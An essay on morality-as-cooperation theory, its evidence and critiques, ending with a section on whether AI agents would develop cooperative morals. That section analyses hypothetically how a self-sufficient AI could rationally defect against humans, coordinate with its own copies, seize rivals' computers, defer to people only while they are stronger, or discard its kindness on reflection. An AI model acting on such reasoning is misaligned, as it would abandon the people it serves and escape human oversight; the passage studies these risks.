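# Morality as cooperation, and whether AI needs humanlike moral dispositions

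## The theory: seven problems of cooperation and seven kinds of morality

Morality-as-cooperation is the theory that human morals are a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation in social life. It is relevant to AI because AI agents that deal with people and with one another may face some of the same problems. It is an open question whether they would reach the same solutions unaided, or whether they need to reach them at all.

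Oliver Scott Curry developed the theory at the London School of Economics and then at Oxford. In his doctoral thesis, *Morality as natural history* (2005), he set out to update David Hume's account of the moral passions with evolutionary biology, and sorted cooperation into four types. In a later book chapter, *Morality as Cooperation* (2016), he used the theory to explain seven kinds of morality. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) gives the most compact statement of the theory and tests it on the ethnographic records of 60 societies.

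The idea that morality has something to do with cooperation is old, and the 2016 chapter quotes versions of it from Aristotle, Hume and John Rawls. Curry adds the claim that there are many problems of cooperation and that we can use game theory to list them.

### Why "selfish" replicators cooperate

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the best choice for each party depends on what the others choose. In a zero-sum game, such as poker, where money only changes hands, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a non-zero-sum game, both sides can do better by cooperating, as when two people carry a sofa that neither could lift alone.

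The evolutionary account starts with replicators, such as genes, which make copies of themselves. Biologists call them selfish only in the technical sense that they promote their own replication. A gene can do that at the expense of other genes or by cooperating with them, and when cooperation would benefit all the genes involved, those that cooperate can outcompete those that don't. Selection for cooperative strategies helped produce cells, chromosomes and many-celled bodies. It also shaped relations between individuals, which is why Curry writes in his thesis that under certain circumstances "selfish genes will build selfless people". According to Curry and colleagues, humans come from a line of primates that has lived in groups for 50 million years, and they have spent two million years as closely collaborating hunter-gatherers.

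Culture builds on the instincts that natural selection left. People invent rules and tools, such as calendars, written contracts, money and land registries, that extend cooperation further than instinct would. Curry counts both the instincts and these inventions as morality. Together they motivate people to cooperate and give them standards for judging whether others have.

### The seven problems

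A cooperation problem is a recurring type of non-zero-sum interaction in which mutual benefit is possible but not automatic. The obstacle and the remedy differ from one type to the next.

| Problem | Game or biological model | Solution | Moral domain | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allocating resources to kin | Kin selection | Recognise relatives and help them when the benefit is large enough | Family values | Looking after a frail parent |
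| Coordinating to mutual advantage | Coordination games, such as the stag hunt | Conventions, leaders, signals, badges of membership | Group loyalty | Turning up when the team is counting on you |
| Social exchange | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Conditional cooperation, such as tit-for-tat | Reciprocity | Returning a favour |
| Conflict, settled by hawkish display | Hawk–dove contest | Show fighting ability instead of fighting | Bravery | Bearing pain without complaint |
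| Conflict, settled by dovish display | Hawk–dove contest | Defer to the stronger party | Respect | Using a judge's proper title |
| Conflict over something divisible | Bargaining problem | Split it by bargaining power, equally between equals | Fairness | One child cuts the cake, the other chooses |
| Conflict over something already held | Hawk–dove contest with an owner | Defer to whoever had it first | Property rights | Leaving a seat alone because a coat is on it |

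The account of kinship rests on a result of the biologist William Hamilton. A gene can spread by causing its carrier to help others who carry copies of it, and relatives are the most likely to carry them. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favors helping when rB > C, where B is the benefit to the recipient and C is the cost to the helper, both measured in expected offspring, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness is roughly the chance that the recipient carries the same gene by shared descent, which is one half for a full sibling and one eighth for a first cousin. Selection therefore favors giving up one offspring if a sibling gains more than two as a result, or a cousin more than eight. Curry derives from this the duty to care for children and the praise people give to those who help their families. He also includes the ban on incest here, since inbreeding harms the offspring of close kin.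 Kinship fits a little awkwardly under the heading of mutual benefit, though, because the gene can spread even when the helper loses by helping.

In a coordination game, the players may have no motive to cheat, but they are uncertain what the others will do. In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both would prefer the stag, but a hunter who goes after it alone goes hungry, so each needs a reason to expect the other to come. Curry borrows an animal example from Darwin, who described baboons turning over a large stone together and sharing the insects underneath. Custom, leadership and signalling all provide a reason to expect cooperation, and so does the human ability to work out what someone else is thinking. Curry traces friendship, loyalty and keeping to local conventions to this problem. He also includes favouring one's own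 group, but the theory describes what people consider good and does not recommend it.

### Social exchange: the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Exchange creates the problem of free riders, who benefit from others' cooperation without cooperating themselves. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets the reward R = 3, and if both defect, each gets P = 1. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets the temptation payoff T = 5 and the cooperator gets S = 0.

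If the game is played only once, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting against a cooperator earns 5 instead of 3, and defecting against a defector earns 1 instead of 0. Two sensible players therefore end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repetition changes this. Suppose that after every round there is a chance w of another, and that each player cooperates until the other defects and then never cooperates again. A player who keeps cooperating expects

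3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 / (1 − w).

A player who defects now takes 5 at once, and then 1 in every later round:

5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w / (1 − w).

Cooperating does at least as well when 3 / (1 − w) ≥ 5 + w / (1 − w), which simplifies to w ≥ 0.5. In general the threshold is (T − R) / (T − P), here 2/4. If the chance of another round is 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. At 0.2 the figures are 3.75 and 5.25, so defection is better. Defecting gains 2 today and loses 2 in every round that follows, so it stops being attractive once the players can expect, on average, at least one more round.

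The result assumes that the other player is also cooperating conditionally. Cooperating with someone who always defects never raises a player's payoff, and a population of defectors can keep defecting. Under this strategy, a single mistake also ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat, which opens by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, is more forgiving, but a rival can exploit this by alternating between defecting and cooperating, collecting 5, 0, 5, 0. With the payoffs used here, alternating yields more than steady cooperation unless w is at least two thirds.

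Curry interprets many ordinary moral feelings as components of such strategies. Trust leads people to cooperate first, gratitude leads them to return benefits, and the desire for revenge leads them to return injuries. Apology and forgiveness restart an exchange that has broken down. Full reciprocity of this kind seems rare in other species, and *Morality as Cooperation* marks even the usual example, vampire bats, as uncertain.

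### Conflict as an opportunity to cooperate

The remaining four domains come from ways of avoiding fights. Two sides in a quarrel over food or territory share an interest in not fighting, because a fight takes time and energy and can injure them, so the quarrel isn't zero-sum. Suppose the food is worth 4 and the loser of a fight suffers an injury worth −10. Two evenly matched animals that both fight (two "hawks") can each expect (4 − 10) / 2 = −3. If one gives way, as a "dove" does, it gets 0 and the other gets 4, so both do better than they could expect to by fighting.

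The remaining problem is deciding who gives way in a contest. Each side shows reliable signs of its fighting ability, and the weaker one yields. Curry thinks this produced two sets of virtues that look like opposites. The hawkish set includes bravery, fortitude and generosity, since only the strong can give so much away. The dovish set includes humility, deference and obedience. Hume had already separated "heroic" from "monkish" virtues, and Curry suggests that they are two halves of one strategy. Once a group knows its members' relative strength, it can skip the contest and go by rank. The derivation seems looser for bravery than for respect, because people often praise courage in battle, where the display of strength has not prevented the fight.

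When the parties can divide the prize, they face a bargaining problem. One solution is to divide it in proportion to bargaining power, so equals get equal shares. Possession can also settle the dispute, even when the parties are equally strong. Under this rule, the owner fights if challenged and the newcomer gives way. With the numbers above, a newcomer who attacks an owner prepared to fight expects −3 instead of 0, and neither side gains by breaking the rule. Many territorial animals behave as if they followed it.

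Two of these solutions depend on the parties' relative power, which matters for anyone who hopes to derive a kind ethics from the theory. Parties with equal power get equal shares. A much weaker party must defer and accept a smaller share, and this still counts as a solution because both sides avoid a fight. Curry accepts this implication, at least for respect. He predicts that people will see deference as moral where power is plainly unequal, as between officers and soldiers, and as obsolete in societies that are more equal or claim to be.

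The seven solutions can also conflict. The 2016 chapter opens with someone about to leave to defend their country when their mother calls to say that she is seriously ill. For Curry and colleagues, a moral dilemma is a conflict between forms of cooperation. They predict that people will condemn a cooperative act only when it comes at the expense of a larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally work together to rob a bank, and that people will see behaviour with no bearing on cooperation as morally neutral. The list could grow beyond seven, since game theorists may describe more problems of cooperation, and each would be a candidate for another kind of morality.

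### Function and mechanism

A trait's function is what it is for, and its mechanism is the psychology or other machinery that carries out that function. On this account, the function of parental love is to get resources to kin, and the mechanism is the love itself, which involves no thought of genes. In a comment printed with the 2019 paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that the paper contains no psychology, since it doesn't cover how people come to make moral judgements or the part played by reason and emotion. Curry and colleagues replied that morality-as-cooperation is a higher-level theory about function, from which researchers can derive predictions about mechanisms. Some of those predictions need an extra assumption. For example, Curry and colleagues have to assume that moral thought has some innate machinery in order to predict that this machinery has several distinct parts.

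So the theory alone leaves open what motivates a cooperator. Cooperation is instrumental when a party cooperates only because, and only while, doing so serves its other goals. It is intrinsic when the party values the other party or the rule itself, and cooperates even when defecting would benefit it more. An instrumental player of the game above stops cooperating as soon as the chance of another round falls below one half. In another of Curry's opening examples, you borrow £10 from a wealthy friend, who forgets about it. Since the friend won't retaliate, a purely instrumental borrower has little reason to repay the money, but many people would still feel that they owed it.

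Curry and colleagues partly explain why selection would favor people who keep their obligations even at a loss. They argue that evolved morals work as conditional rules, not as open-ended calculations of advantage. A rule such as "repay what you borrow" can benefit someone on average and still lead them to repay when doing so leaves them worse off. In his commentary on the paper, the economist Herbert Gintis points out that people enjoy keeping to rules, feel ashamed when they break them, and will punish rule-breakers even when this harms them and they have no prospect of a return. The philosopher David Wong, another commentator, suggests that the adaptation that lets humans cooperate may be a disposition to find relationships satisfying for their own sake. Neither observation follows from the game theory, which shows when cooperation is beneficial. A creature that calculated well enough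 could in principle secure much of that cooperation without guilt or affection.

### The contrast with moral foundations theory

Moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004, has the best-known rival list of moral domains. Its standard version has five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty to the ingroup, authority and purity. Haidt and Joseph compiled their list by surveying earlier work on morality, whereas Curry starts from types of game and asks which morals each would produce.

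The two lists overlap on loyalty, authority and fairness. Curry and colleagues complain that moral foundations theory has no foundation dedicated to kin, reciprocity, bravery or property, though Curry acknowledged in a 2016 comparison that care partly covers kinship and that fairness covers exchange as well as division. He objected there that the categories combine problems that game theory separates. Returning a favour solves a repeated prisoner's dilemma and splitting a windfall solves a bargaining problem, so a person could care a great deal about one and little about the other.

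The theories disagree outright about care and purity, because Curry predicts that neither is a moral domain in its own right. Bloom thinks that hitting someone may be close to the core of morality. Curry and his co-authors answer that people judge harm by its cooperative setting. People condemn battery, approve of punishment and self-defence, and are neutral about some of the harm done in open competition. Curry and his co-authors treat disgust the same way, arguing that avoiding rotten food is not a moral matter but leaving a corpse where it may infect the neighbours is. Curry's research group at Oxford, the Morality-as-Cooperation Lab, does not regard this bold position as settled. It lists sympathy, honesty, purity and liberty as values the theory has yet to explain, and allows that there might be "more to morality than cooperation".

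## How well the theory explains human morality

Curry claims that people everywhere approve of the seven kinds of cooperation, and also that morality consists of nothing else. The evidence for universal approval is fairly good, but the evidence that morality consists only of cooperation is much weaker, mainly because researchers testing the theory have mostly looked for the seven values.

### The survey of 60 societies

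Curry and colleagues predicted that no culture would consider any of the seven behaviours morally bad. They tested this on a standard sample of 60 societies from six world regions, drawn from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies (anthropologists' descriptions of particular societies). The sample includes a society only if the archive holds at least 1,200 pages on it and a trained ethnographer with a working knowledge of the language spent more than a year there. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs, mostly on ethics and norms, from 603 sources published between 1704 and 2009. They then checked whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad.

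They found moral judgements in 761 paragraphs. Some covered more than one behaviour, which gave 962 observations, and 961 of these were positive.

| Behaviour | Approving paragraphs | Societies, out of 60 | Agreement between coders (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 218 | 54 | 0.75 |
| Helping kin | 214 | 47 | 0.52 |
| Helping the group | 127 | 44 | 0.47 |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 43 | 0.66 |
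| Respecting superiors | 133 | 35 | 0.56 |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 | 0.65 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 9 | 0.14 |

The one exception comes from the Chuuk of Micronesia. One ethnographer reported that they admired open theft because it showed dominance and a lack of fear. Seven other paragraphs describe the Chuuk valuing respect for property, so Curry and colleagues interpret the exception as a case of a hawkish display overriding property rights.

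The survey seriously weakens the case for strong forms of relativism. John Locke wrote in 1690 that almost every rule of virtue is held in contempt by some whole society. Curry and colleagues found no society that held any of the seven cooperative behaviors in contempt.

### How far to trust the coding

Curry and Mullins first coded all 3,460 paragraphs and resolved their differences. They then gave the 1,426 paragraphs they thought relevant to a third coder, who did not know the hypothesis. Agreement was moderate overall, with a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For fairness, kappa was only 0.14, because the third coder had counted praise of sharing in general, while Curry and Mullins required a division that settled or prevented a dispute. The three then discussed their disagreements until none remained, so the published figures do not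 come from independent coding.

The coders' disagreements threaten the main result less than they might seem to, because they were about whether a paragraph contained a moral judgement on, say, loyalty, and never about whether the judgement was positive or negative. A bigger worry is that the coders were told to count the bare phrase "family loyalty" or "property rights" as evidence that people thought the behaviour good. According to their supplement, Curry and colleagues also searched the archive for words that already carry praise, such as "brave", "loyalty" and "fair", alongside words of blame such as "coward" and "thief". An ethnographer whose hosts disapproved of risking one's life for glory might well have written "reckless", and a coder might not have filed that under bravery. The figure of 99.9% therefore probably overstates how one-sided the world's moral opinions are, though it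 is hard to believe that better wording would have turned up many societies that condemn helping relatives.

Coders looked for moral judgements of seven behaviours in 60 societies and found them in 264 of the 420 possible combinations. The study did not count a missing judgement as evidence against the theory. Only the Libyan Bedouin and the Taiwan Hokkien show all seven values, while the Somali and the Khasi show one each. Curry and colleagues attribute the gaps to thin records and have some evidence for this, since societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more of the values (a correlation of 0.43). Fairness may be universal, but the study found it in only 9 of the 60 societies, which is too few to show that it is.

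The study also did not measure how strongly people held each value or which values they put first. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies ranked family above group while others ranked group above family, and that some felt an overwhelming duty to take revenge while others gave it up for group solidarity. Revenge is an example of what a search for approval can miss. The theory counts it as a form of reciprocity, and the coding scheme lists avenging a relative under family values. But Karen Ericksen and Heather Horton, in an older comparative study that Curry and colleagues cite as support, found that people considered vengeance by a kin group legitimate in 90 of 168 societies, which apparently leaves 78 where they did not.

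### Later tests

Curry, Chesters and Van Lissa (2019), in *Mapping morality with a compass*, tested the theory with a questionnaire. On its relevance scale, people rate how much considerations, such as whether someone kept a promise, matter when they decide what is right or wrong. On its judgement scale, they agree or disagree with statements such as "You should always be loyal to your family". The theory predicts that the answers will fall into seven clusters, one for each domain.

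Among 1,392 British adults, both scales produced the seven clusters. Among 469 Americans, the relevance scale again produced all seven, but the judgement scale produced only five, with group loyalty merging into reciprocity and bravery into deference. The seven-cluster model also fitted the judgement scale unacceptably badly in both countries on one standard measure. *Validation of Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire in Turkey*, an independent test of a Turkish version, treats the 2019 results as support for the relevance scale alone.

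The seven clusters are weaker evidence for the theory than they seem, because Curry and his co-authors wrote the items with the seven domains in mind. They then cut the items from 154 to 42, partly by keeping those that correlated best with others in the same domain. The three relevance items for bravery ask whether someone acted heroically, showed courage or was brave. These questions are so similar that people's answers to them should be expected to correlate.

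The comparison with moral foundations theory is more informative, because that theory's questionnaire could equally have produced its own five clusters and did not. Curry had predicted that care would not form a separate domain, and it merged with fairness. However, people rated the purity items as relevant to morality, which Curry and colleagues concede appears to contradict their prediction. Among British participants, purity also formed its own cluster on the judgement scale. Curry and colleagues suggest that disgust may be a mechanism that helps with several cooperation problems. The review *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* also faults morality as cooperation for neglecting disgust.

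The seven values seem to capture real differences between people. *Morality as cooperation, politics as conflict*, by van Leeuwen, van Lissa and colleagues, reports a consistent link between political conservatism and deference in samples from the US, Denmark and the Netherlands, and in an international online sample.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used word-counting software to extend the ethnographic survey to 256 societies. They built dictionaries for the seven values, in which "clan" counts towards family and "gallant" towards heroism, and applied them to 9,653 paragraphs on ethics. The software found six of the seven values in most societies, ranging from 74% for reciprocity to 90% for group loyalty. It found fairness in 47%.

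Alfano and his co-authors point out that these figures are too high. The software found fairness in 58% of the original 60 societies, while human coders had found it in 15%. Of the paragraphs that humans had already coded, the software flagged 579 as being about family values, and 469 of those were false alarms. Agreement between the software and the humans, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.08 for fairness to 0.25 for family. Word counts also don't distinguish praise from blame, so a sentence that calls helping relatives good gets the same score as one that calls it bad. The study therefore adds little evidence that people everywhere approve of cooperative behavior. It does suggest that the original 60 societies were not unusual, since ethnographers used moral words at much the same rate when writing about them as when writing about the other societies.

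Several of the passages that Alfano and colleagues then read themselves describe admired theft, much as in Chuuk. In these passages, Bedouin are proud of taking an enemy's cattle, and Pashtun adults encourage children to steal. One ethnographer of the Navajo reports that they see no moral obligation to return help, although another describes them as careful to repay every debt. An ethnographer of the !Kung San of southern Africa writes that they do not value fighting or have an ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity, and that their heroes are healers.

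Alfano and colleagues think such cases show moral values competing with each other. That seems reasonable for theft, since the admirers praise the thief's daring. It fits the !Kung less well, because there is no rival value in the passage that outweighs bravery. But the !Kung case isn't a clear counterexample to the theory either, because bravery in Curry's scheme includes bearing pain and taking risks to help others, and the !Kung may admire both.

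Curry has also extended the theory by combining its elements into what he calls "moral molecules". Filial piety, for instance, is family values plus deference, and honour is reciprocity plus heroism. Alfano and colleagues found examples of both in the ethnographies. Combining elements lets the theory cover more ordinary moral terms, but it also makes the theory easier to fit after the fact. There are 120 ways to combine two or more of the seven elements, and a reader could probably match most values to one of them.

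### Morals that seem to go beyond cooperation

Bloom points out that Curry has to show both that people moralise cooperation and that they don't moralise other things. Bloom thinks they plainly do moralise other things, and his main example is sex. He argues that when people are outraged at a man who has sex with a pig, it is not because they think he is a poor cooperator.

Curry and colleagues answer with cooperative explanations for several sexual rules. On their account, adultery breaks an exchange of fidelity for support, eloping defies elders, monogamy shares out mates equally, and "poaching" someone's partner ignores prior possession. Bestiality is shameful because it suggests that a man cannot attract a mate. They offer these as hypotheses. The explanation of adultery is plausible, but the one for bestiality would explain ridicule better than outrage. They also suggest that seeing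 sexual partners as possessions could explain why people have treated rape as a form of theft. That may be true of some old laws, but it leaves out the wrong that most people would now say the rapist has done to the victim.

A re-analysis of the World Values Survey, listed in their supplement, gives a further reason for caution. Differences between countries accounted for 9% of the variation in views on cooperative matters such as lying, but 22% on reproductive matters such as homosexuality. The theory can allow for this if the value of sexual cooperation varies more from place to place, but someone would have to show that it does.

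Bloom's other examples are hitting people and the treatment of the dead. The reply about hitting depends on the prediction about zero-sum contests, discussed below. Curry and colleagues appeal to public health to explain the treatment of corpses. This seems incomplete, because many people would object to someone throwing their mother's ashes in a bin even though ashes carry no risk of infection.

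He also asks why cooperation should feel obligatory. Most people like ice cream without thinking they have a duty to eat it, and rats and dogs cooperate, presumably without any idea of right and wrong. He argues that the demands of cooperation therefore can't be enough to explain morality. Curry and colleagues reply that other people really do impose moral demands on us, and that some things promote cooperation whether we like it or not. People who want to cooperate therefore have reason to appeal to a shared standard and not just to their own preferences. This explains fairly well what a sense of obligation is for, but not why humans have one and dogs, which face some of the same problems, apparently don't.

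Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, psychologists who also commented on the paper, argue that morals are often destructive or self-serving. They cite the Indian prohibition on killing cows, which they blame for overgrazing and hunger, and the ban on selling kidneys, which blocks trades that could benefit both sides. They also describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another and could then split the earnings equally or three to one. Each player thought the split that paid them more was fairer.

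Curry and colleagues accept most of this and say that the theory predicts it. Strategies for cooperation are not the same as altruism, so people will prefer whichever form of cooperation benefits them most. Evolved strategies will also misfire, especially on new problems such as organ transplants. Their answer on self-interest is convincing, since two people can both want a bargain and still argue over its terms. Their answer on cows is weaker. They suggest that people may protect cows as family members, as symbols of the group, out of gratitude or as displays of wealth. Any of these could be right, but without a test to choose between them, the theory doesn't yet explain much about why people protect cows.

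Wong objects that the theory is too narrow. He agrees that morality helps people cooperate but thinks it also helps them organise their own motives around an idea of a worthwhile life, which can demand more than cooperation does. His examples are personal autonomy and the Confucian appreciation of ritual, which people value partly for its grace and beauty. Curry and colleagues reply that humans have many goals and that only the cooperative ones are moral. That may be a sensible way to use the word "moral", but it settles the disagreement by definition. If someone regards a wasted life as a moral failing, that is evidence against the theory, but Curry and colleagues' definition makes the judgement non-moral.

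### Larger cooperation and zero-sum contests

The theory explains most of these cases with two claims. The first is that people always judge behaviour by whether it promotes cooperation. The second is that they condemn cooperation only when it undermines a larger cooperation. Loyal bank robbers are condemned because their teamwork undermines the much wider cooperation that property rights make possible. By the same rule, people approve of an employee who disobeys her boss to report a crime, because she breaks a smaller cooperation to protect a larger one.

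It is hard to tell which of two kinds of cooperation is larger, because Curry and colleagues don't say whether to count the people involved, the benefits or something else. Wong mentions an old Chinese disagreement as an example. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, whereas the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow righteousness over his father. Both positions promote a kind of cooperation, so without a measure of size the theory can fit either. The Chuuk case has the same problem, because nobody has shown that admiring a bold thief brings about more cooperation than respecting property would.

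The commitment also fits poorly with part of Curry and colleagues' reply to Smith and Kurzban, who point out that many people think it wrong to kill one person to save five, even though saving five looks like the larger cooperation. Curry and colleagues answer that morals work as conditional rules. If so, people must sometimes apply a rule even when a larger cooperation is at stake, and the theory needs to predict when they will. People condemn the loyal bank robber and also refuse to sacrifice one person for five, and it isn't obvious that the same principle produces both judgements.

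Curry and colleagues also predict that people will consider harming an opponent in a zero-sum contest morally neutral, because there is no mutual benefit to protect and so the harm breaks no rule of cooperation. They have in mind some aspects of competition for mates and of conflict between groups, and quote the proverb "all's fair in love and war". They say that this prediction still needs testing.

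People hold strong moral views about conduct in war, including the killing of prisoners. Curry could reply that wars are rarely zero-sum, since both sides usually gain from sparing prisoners. That is often true, but not when one side is so much stronger that it gains nothing from restraint. The theory then seems to predict that people will be indifferent to a massacre if it doesn't threaten their other cooperation, yet many would be horrified. To explain their horror, Curry would have to find some wider cooperation that the massacre damages, or say that the horror comes from a disposition that evolved among cooperators and is operating outside its original setting.

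### What would count against the theory

Bloom said he was unsure what would falsify the theory, and mentioned utilitarians who deny that family ties have special moral weight and anarchists who reject deference. Curry and colleagues say such people are outliers. They suggest that these people might be at the extreme end of a normal range, face fewer of the relevant problems of cooperation, be inventing morals that won't last, or be responding to some more valuable form of cooperation.

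Parts of the theory could clearly be refuted. The survey could have found societies that condemned reciprocity or property, but it found none. Some evidence already counts against the prediction about purity. The claim that all morality is cooperation is far harder to refute, because its defenders can describe a moral rule that doesn't seem to fit as one kind of cooperation overriding another, as a by-product, as a type of cooperation that game theorists haven't yet identified, or as not really moral. Any of these answers may be right in a particular case, but together they leave very little that could count as a counterexample unless Curry and his colleagues say in advance which answer applies where.

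They do propose a stricter test. If morals solve problems of cooperation, a society's ranking of the seven values should follow from the problems it faces, and researchers could predict that ranking from things like group size, frequency of warfare and reliance on trade. The machine-reading study did not test such a prediction, but it did compare societies by how they made their living, and found only small differences. Property words made up only 0.04% of the text in the paragraphs on societies with commercial economies, against 0.15% or more for the other ways of making a living. This is slightly awkward for the theory, since commercial societies might seem the most likely to dwell on property, but the dictionary is too crude and the archive too uneven for the result to refute it.

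## Would AI agents develop cooperative morals by themselves?

If human morals are solutions to problems of cooperation, AI agents that face the same problems might develop similar morals without anyone building them in. Agents probably will learn to cooperate when they benefit from it. Whether this would protect people is much less clear, because an AI may come to gain little from cooperating with them.

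### The argument from cooperation

DeLesley Hutchins, an AI researcher, makes the hopeful case in a three-part essay on the forum LessWrong, which shares the title *Morality as Cooperation* with Curry's chapter. Unlike most writers on AI, he invokes the theory by name. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many capable agents, human and artificial, deal with one another.
2. They have different goals, and each mostly pursues its own.
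3. All of them can do better by cooperating, because safety, trade and extra resources help with almost any goal.
4. They can negotiate rules, notice when someone breaks them and punish the offender.
5. They will therefore converge on a shared moral code.
6. Humans belong to the group that the code covers.

Conclusion: AI agents will arrive at a moral code that protects humans.

Hutchins hopes to show this, but he says the sixth premise remains unsolved. He illustrates the rest of the argument with three agents. One wants paperclips and accepts no limits, one wants profit through voluntary trade, and one wants to protect wildlife without violence. The other two have reason to band together against the paperclip maker until it accepts some limits. It can then make as many paperclips as it likes, perhaps from steel the profit-seeker sells it, provided it leaves the others alone. Hutchins expects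 such reasoning to produce liberty, property rights, honesty, respect for authority, a ban on harming others and punishment for free riders.

Parts of Hutchins's argument go beyond Curry's theory. Hutchins tests rules by universalizability, an idea he takes from Immanuel Kant. An agent asks what would happen if everyone were allowed to do the same thing. Hutchins judges the answer by what benefits the group as a whole, whereas Curry's solutions only have to benefit those who adopt them, and some treat the parties unequally. Hutchins also derives liberty and honesty, which Curry's lab lists among the values the theory has yet to explain.

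The Kantian step in Hutchins's argument seems to add little when agents are as selfish as the ones he describes. He calls a code that permits killing logically inconsistent, but a paperclip maker that kills its rivals doesn't contradict itself, because it doesn't care what would happen if everyone did so. Its reason to stop is the threat of retaliation, so the argument depends on whether the other agents can retaliate.

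### How the premises could fail

Hutchins ends his essay with ways the argument could fail. The first premise is false if one AI becomes so dominant that it has nobody to negotiate with. He thinks this is unlikely because several labs have models of similar ability, each model runs as many copies with different instructions, and a takeover would require control of infrastructure that humans now operate. But the copies are no safeguard if they act together, and they may be able to coordinate fairly easily.

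The second premise, that goals differ, seems likely to hold. The third is more doubtful, because cooperation mainly benefits agents that deal with each other often. AIs can exchange information much faster than people can, so they might deal mostly with other AIs and leave humans as a separate group. Hutchins blames this kind of division for most wars and atrocities in human history. He suggests nesting groups inside larger ones, as cities sit inside nations, so that whole groups can negotiate with each other.

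Hutchins concedes that nations cooperate less well than individuals do, partly because a nation can often survive alone. Isolation made Japan poorer under the Tokugawa shoguns, but the country survived. People now maintain the data centers that AIs run on, and Hutchins expects AIs to keep cooperating while they need such services. If people had almost nothing left to offer, AIs would lose that incentive to cooperate.

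The punishment in the fourth premise requires a rough balance of power. A few people together can overpower the strongest individual, and a killer doesn't gain the victim's skills. But a country that conquers its neighbor gains land and factories, and an AI could likewise take over a rival's computers. Hutchins proposes a government that holds most of the force and stops anyone else from gathering too much. He recognises that such a government may turn on its citizens. It is also hard to see how people would keep control of it if AIs were more capable than they were.

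Curry's theory doesn't treat unequal power as a failure, so a world in which humans deferred to AIs could count as a cooperative solution.

Even if the first four premises hold, the fifth doesn't follow. A population of defectors can be stable too, so showing that a good moral code would last doesn't show that agents would reach it.

The sixth premise concerns the moral sphere, the set of beings whose interests count under a moral code. An agent can't ask what would happen if everyone in the group did something until it knows who is in the group. Hutchins would like the moral sphere to be as large as practical, but admits he can't justify this from first principles. He compares humanity's possible position to that of wild animals, which have little to trade and little power to retaliate. Another LessWrong essay, *Morality as "Coordination", vs "Do-Gooding"*, similarly argues that the benefits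 of cooperation give an agent reason to spare its own group and productive outsiders, but that sparing the powerless takes something more, such as empathy or a belief in equal dignity.

### An AI that needs people less

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how self-sufficiency weakens the incentive to cooperate. With the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1), cooperation pays if the chance w of another round is at least 0.5. P is what a player gets in each round once cooperation has broken down. It is low for an AI that relies on people for electricity and repairs, and it rises as the AI learns to manage without them. For the AI, the threshold is

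w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = 2 / (5 − P).

| AI's payoff without cooperation (P) | Chance of another round needed | Average number of further rounds needed | Total from defecting when w = 0.9 (cooperating earns 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 23 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 20 | 31.1 |
| 3 | No chance is high enough | No number is enough | 32 |

An AI that defects gains 2 now and loses 3 − P in every later round. When P is 2.9, it loses only 0.1 a round, so cooperation is worthwhile only if it expects at least 20 more rounds. When P is 3, it loses nothing by defecting and so has no reason to cooperate. People would still have as much reason to cooperate as before, because the human's payoffs haven't changed.

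More power can also increase the temptation to defect. If the AI could seize 10 instead of 5, the threshold would be 0.78 even with P at 1.

This calculation assumes that the only penalty for defecting is the loss of human cooperation. If other AIs also refused to deal with an AI that cheated people, P would fall again, and cooperating with people could be the better choice even for an AI that didn't need them. Other AIs would have a reason to do this if they thought the offender might cheat them next, but less reason if it only ever cheated humans.

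### Which of the seven problems would an AI face?

The entries below apply Curry's seven problems to an AI by analogy. Hutchins doesn't go through the problems one by one, and these entries are inferences from the theory, not experimental findings.

| Problem | With humans | With its own copies |
|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | No, since they share no descent | Possibly, if AIs spread by getting themselves copied |
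| Coordination | Yes, as in traffic | Yes, though copies that reason alike may guess each other's choices |
| Exchange | Yes, while people supply power, hardware or permission | Only if their instructions give them different goals or resources |
| Conflict, settled by hawkish display | Perhaps, though an AI with backups risks little | Hardly, since they are evenly matched |
| Conflict, settled by dovish display | Yes, but the AI has reason to defer only while humans are stronger | Hardly, for the same reason |
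| Conflict over something divisible | Yes, with shares that follow bargaining power | Yes, with equal shares |
| Conflict over something already held | Yes, since people own most of what it might want | Yes, as when two agents need the same file |

Most of the problems an AI shares with humans give it reason to treat humans well only while they have something to offer or withhold. Its reason to cooperate with its own copies is less fragile. By analogy with genes, an exact copy would have a relatedness of 1, so Hamilton's rule would favor helping it whenever the benefit exceeded the cost. But the rule describes what selection favors, so it does not apply where engineers decide which AIs to copy. On this analysis, an AI left to itself might develop something like family values and group loyalty towards other AIs, but respect human property only as long as humans could defend it.

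### Would kindness come with cooperation?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts a similar evolutionary story but draws the opposite conclusion in his essay *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), which does not rely on Curry's theory. Soares thinks that kindness helped our ancestors have more children, presumably by making them better allies, but that other traits could have done the same job. An agent could build a record of honesty, let others inspect its reasoning, or merge with its allies. An AI might therefore have traits that serve the same function as human kindness but work by a different mechanism.

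Even an AI that adopted some of its partners' goals would have to settle how far to adopt them, how long to stay patient and what to treat as cheating. Soares thinks that how humans settle these matters depends on their ancestors' circumstances and on quirks of the brain, and that a very different mind would probably settle them differently. He also worries about what happens when an AI reflects on its own values. Suppose an AI is kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. If it noticed this, it might extend its kindness to people it can't see, or it might get rid of its kindness.

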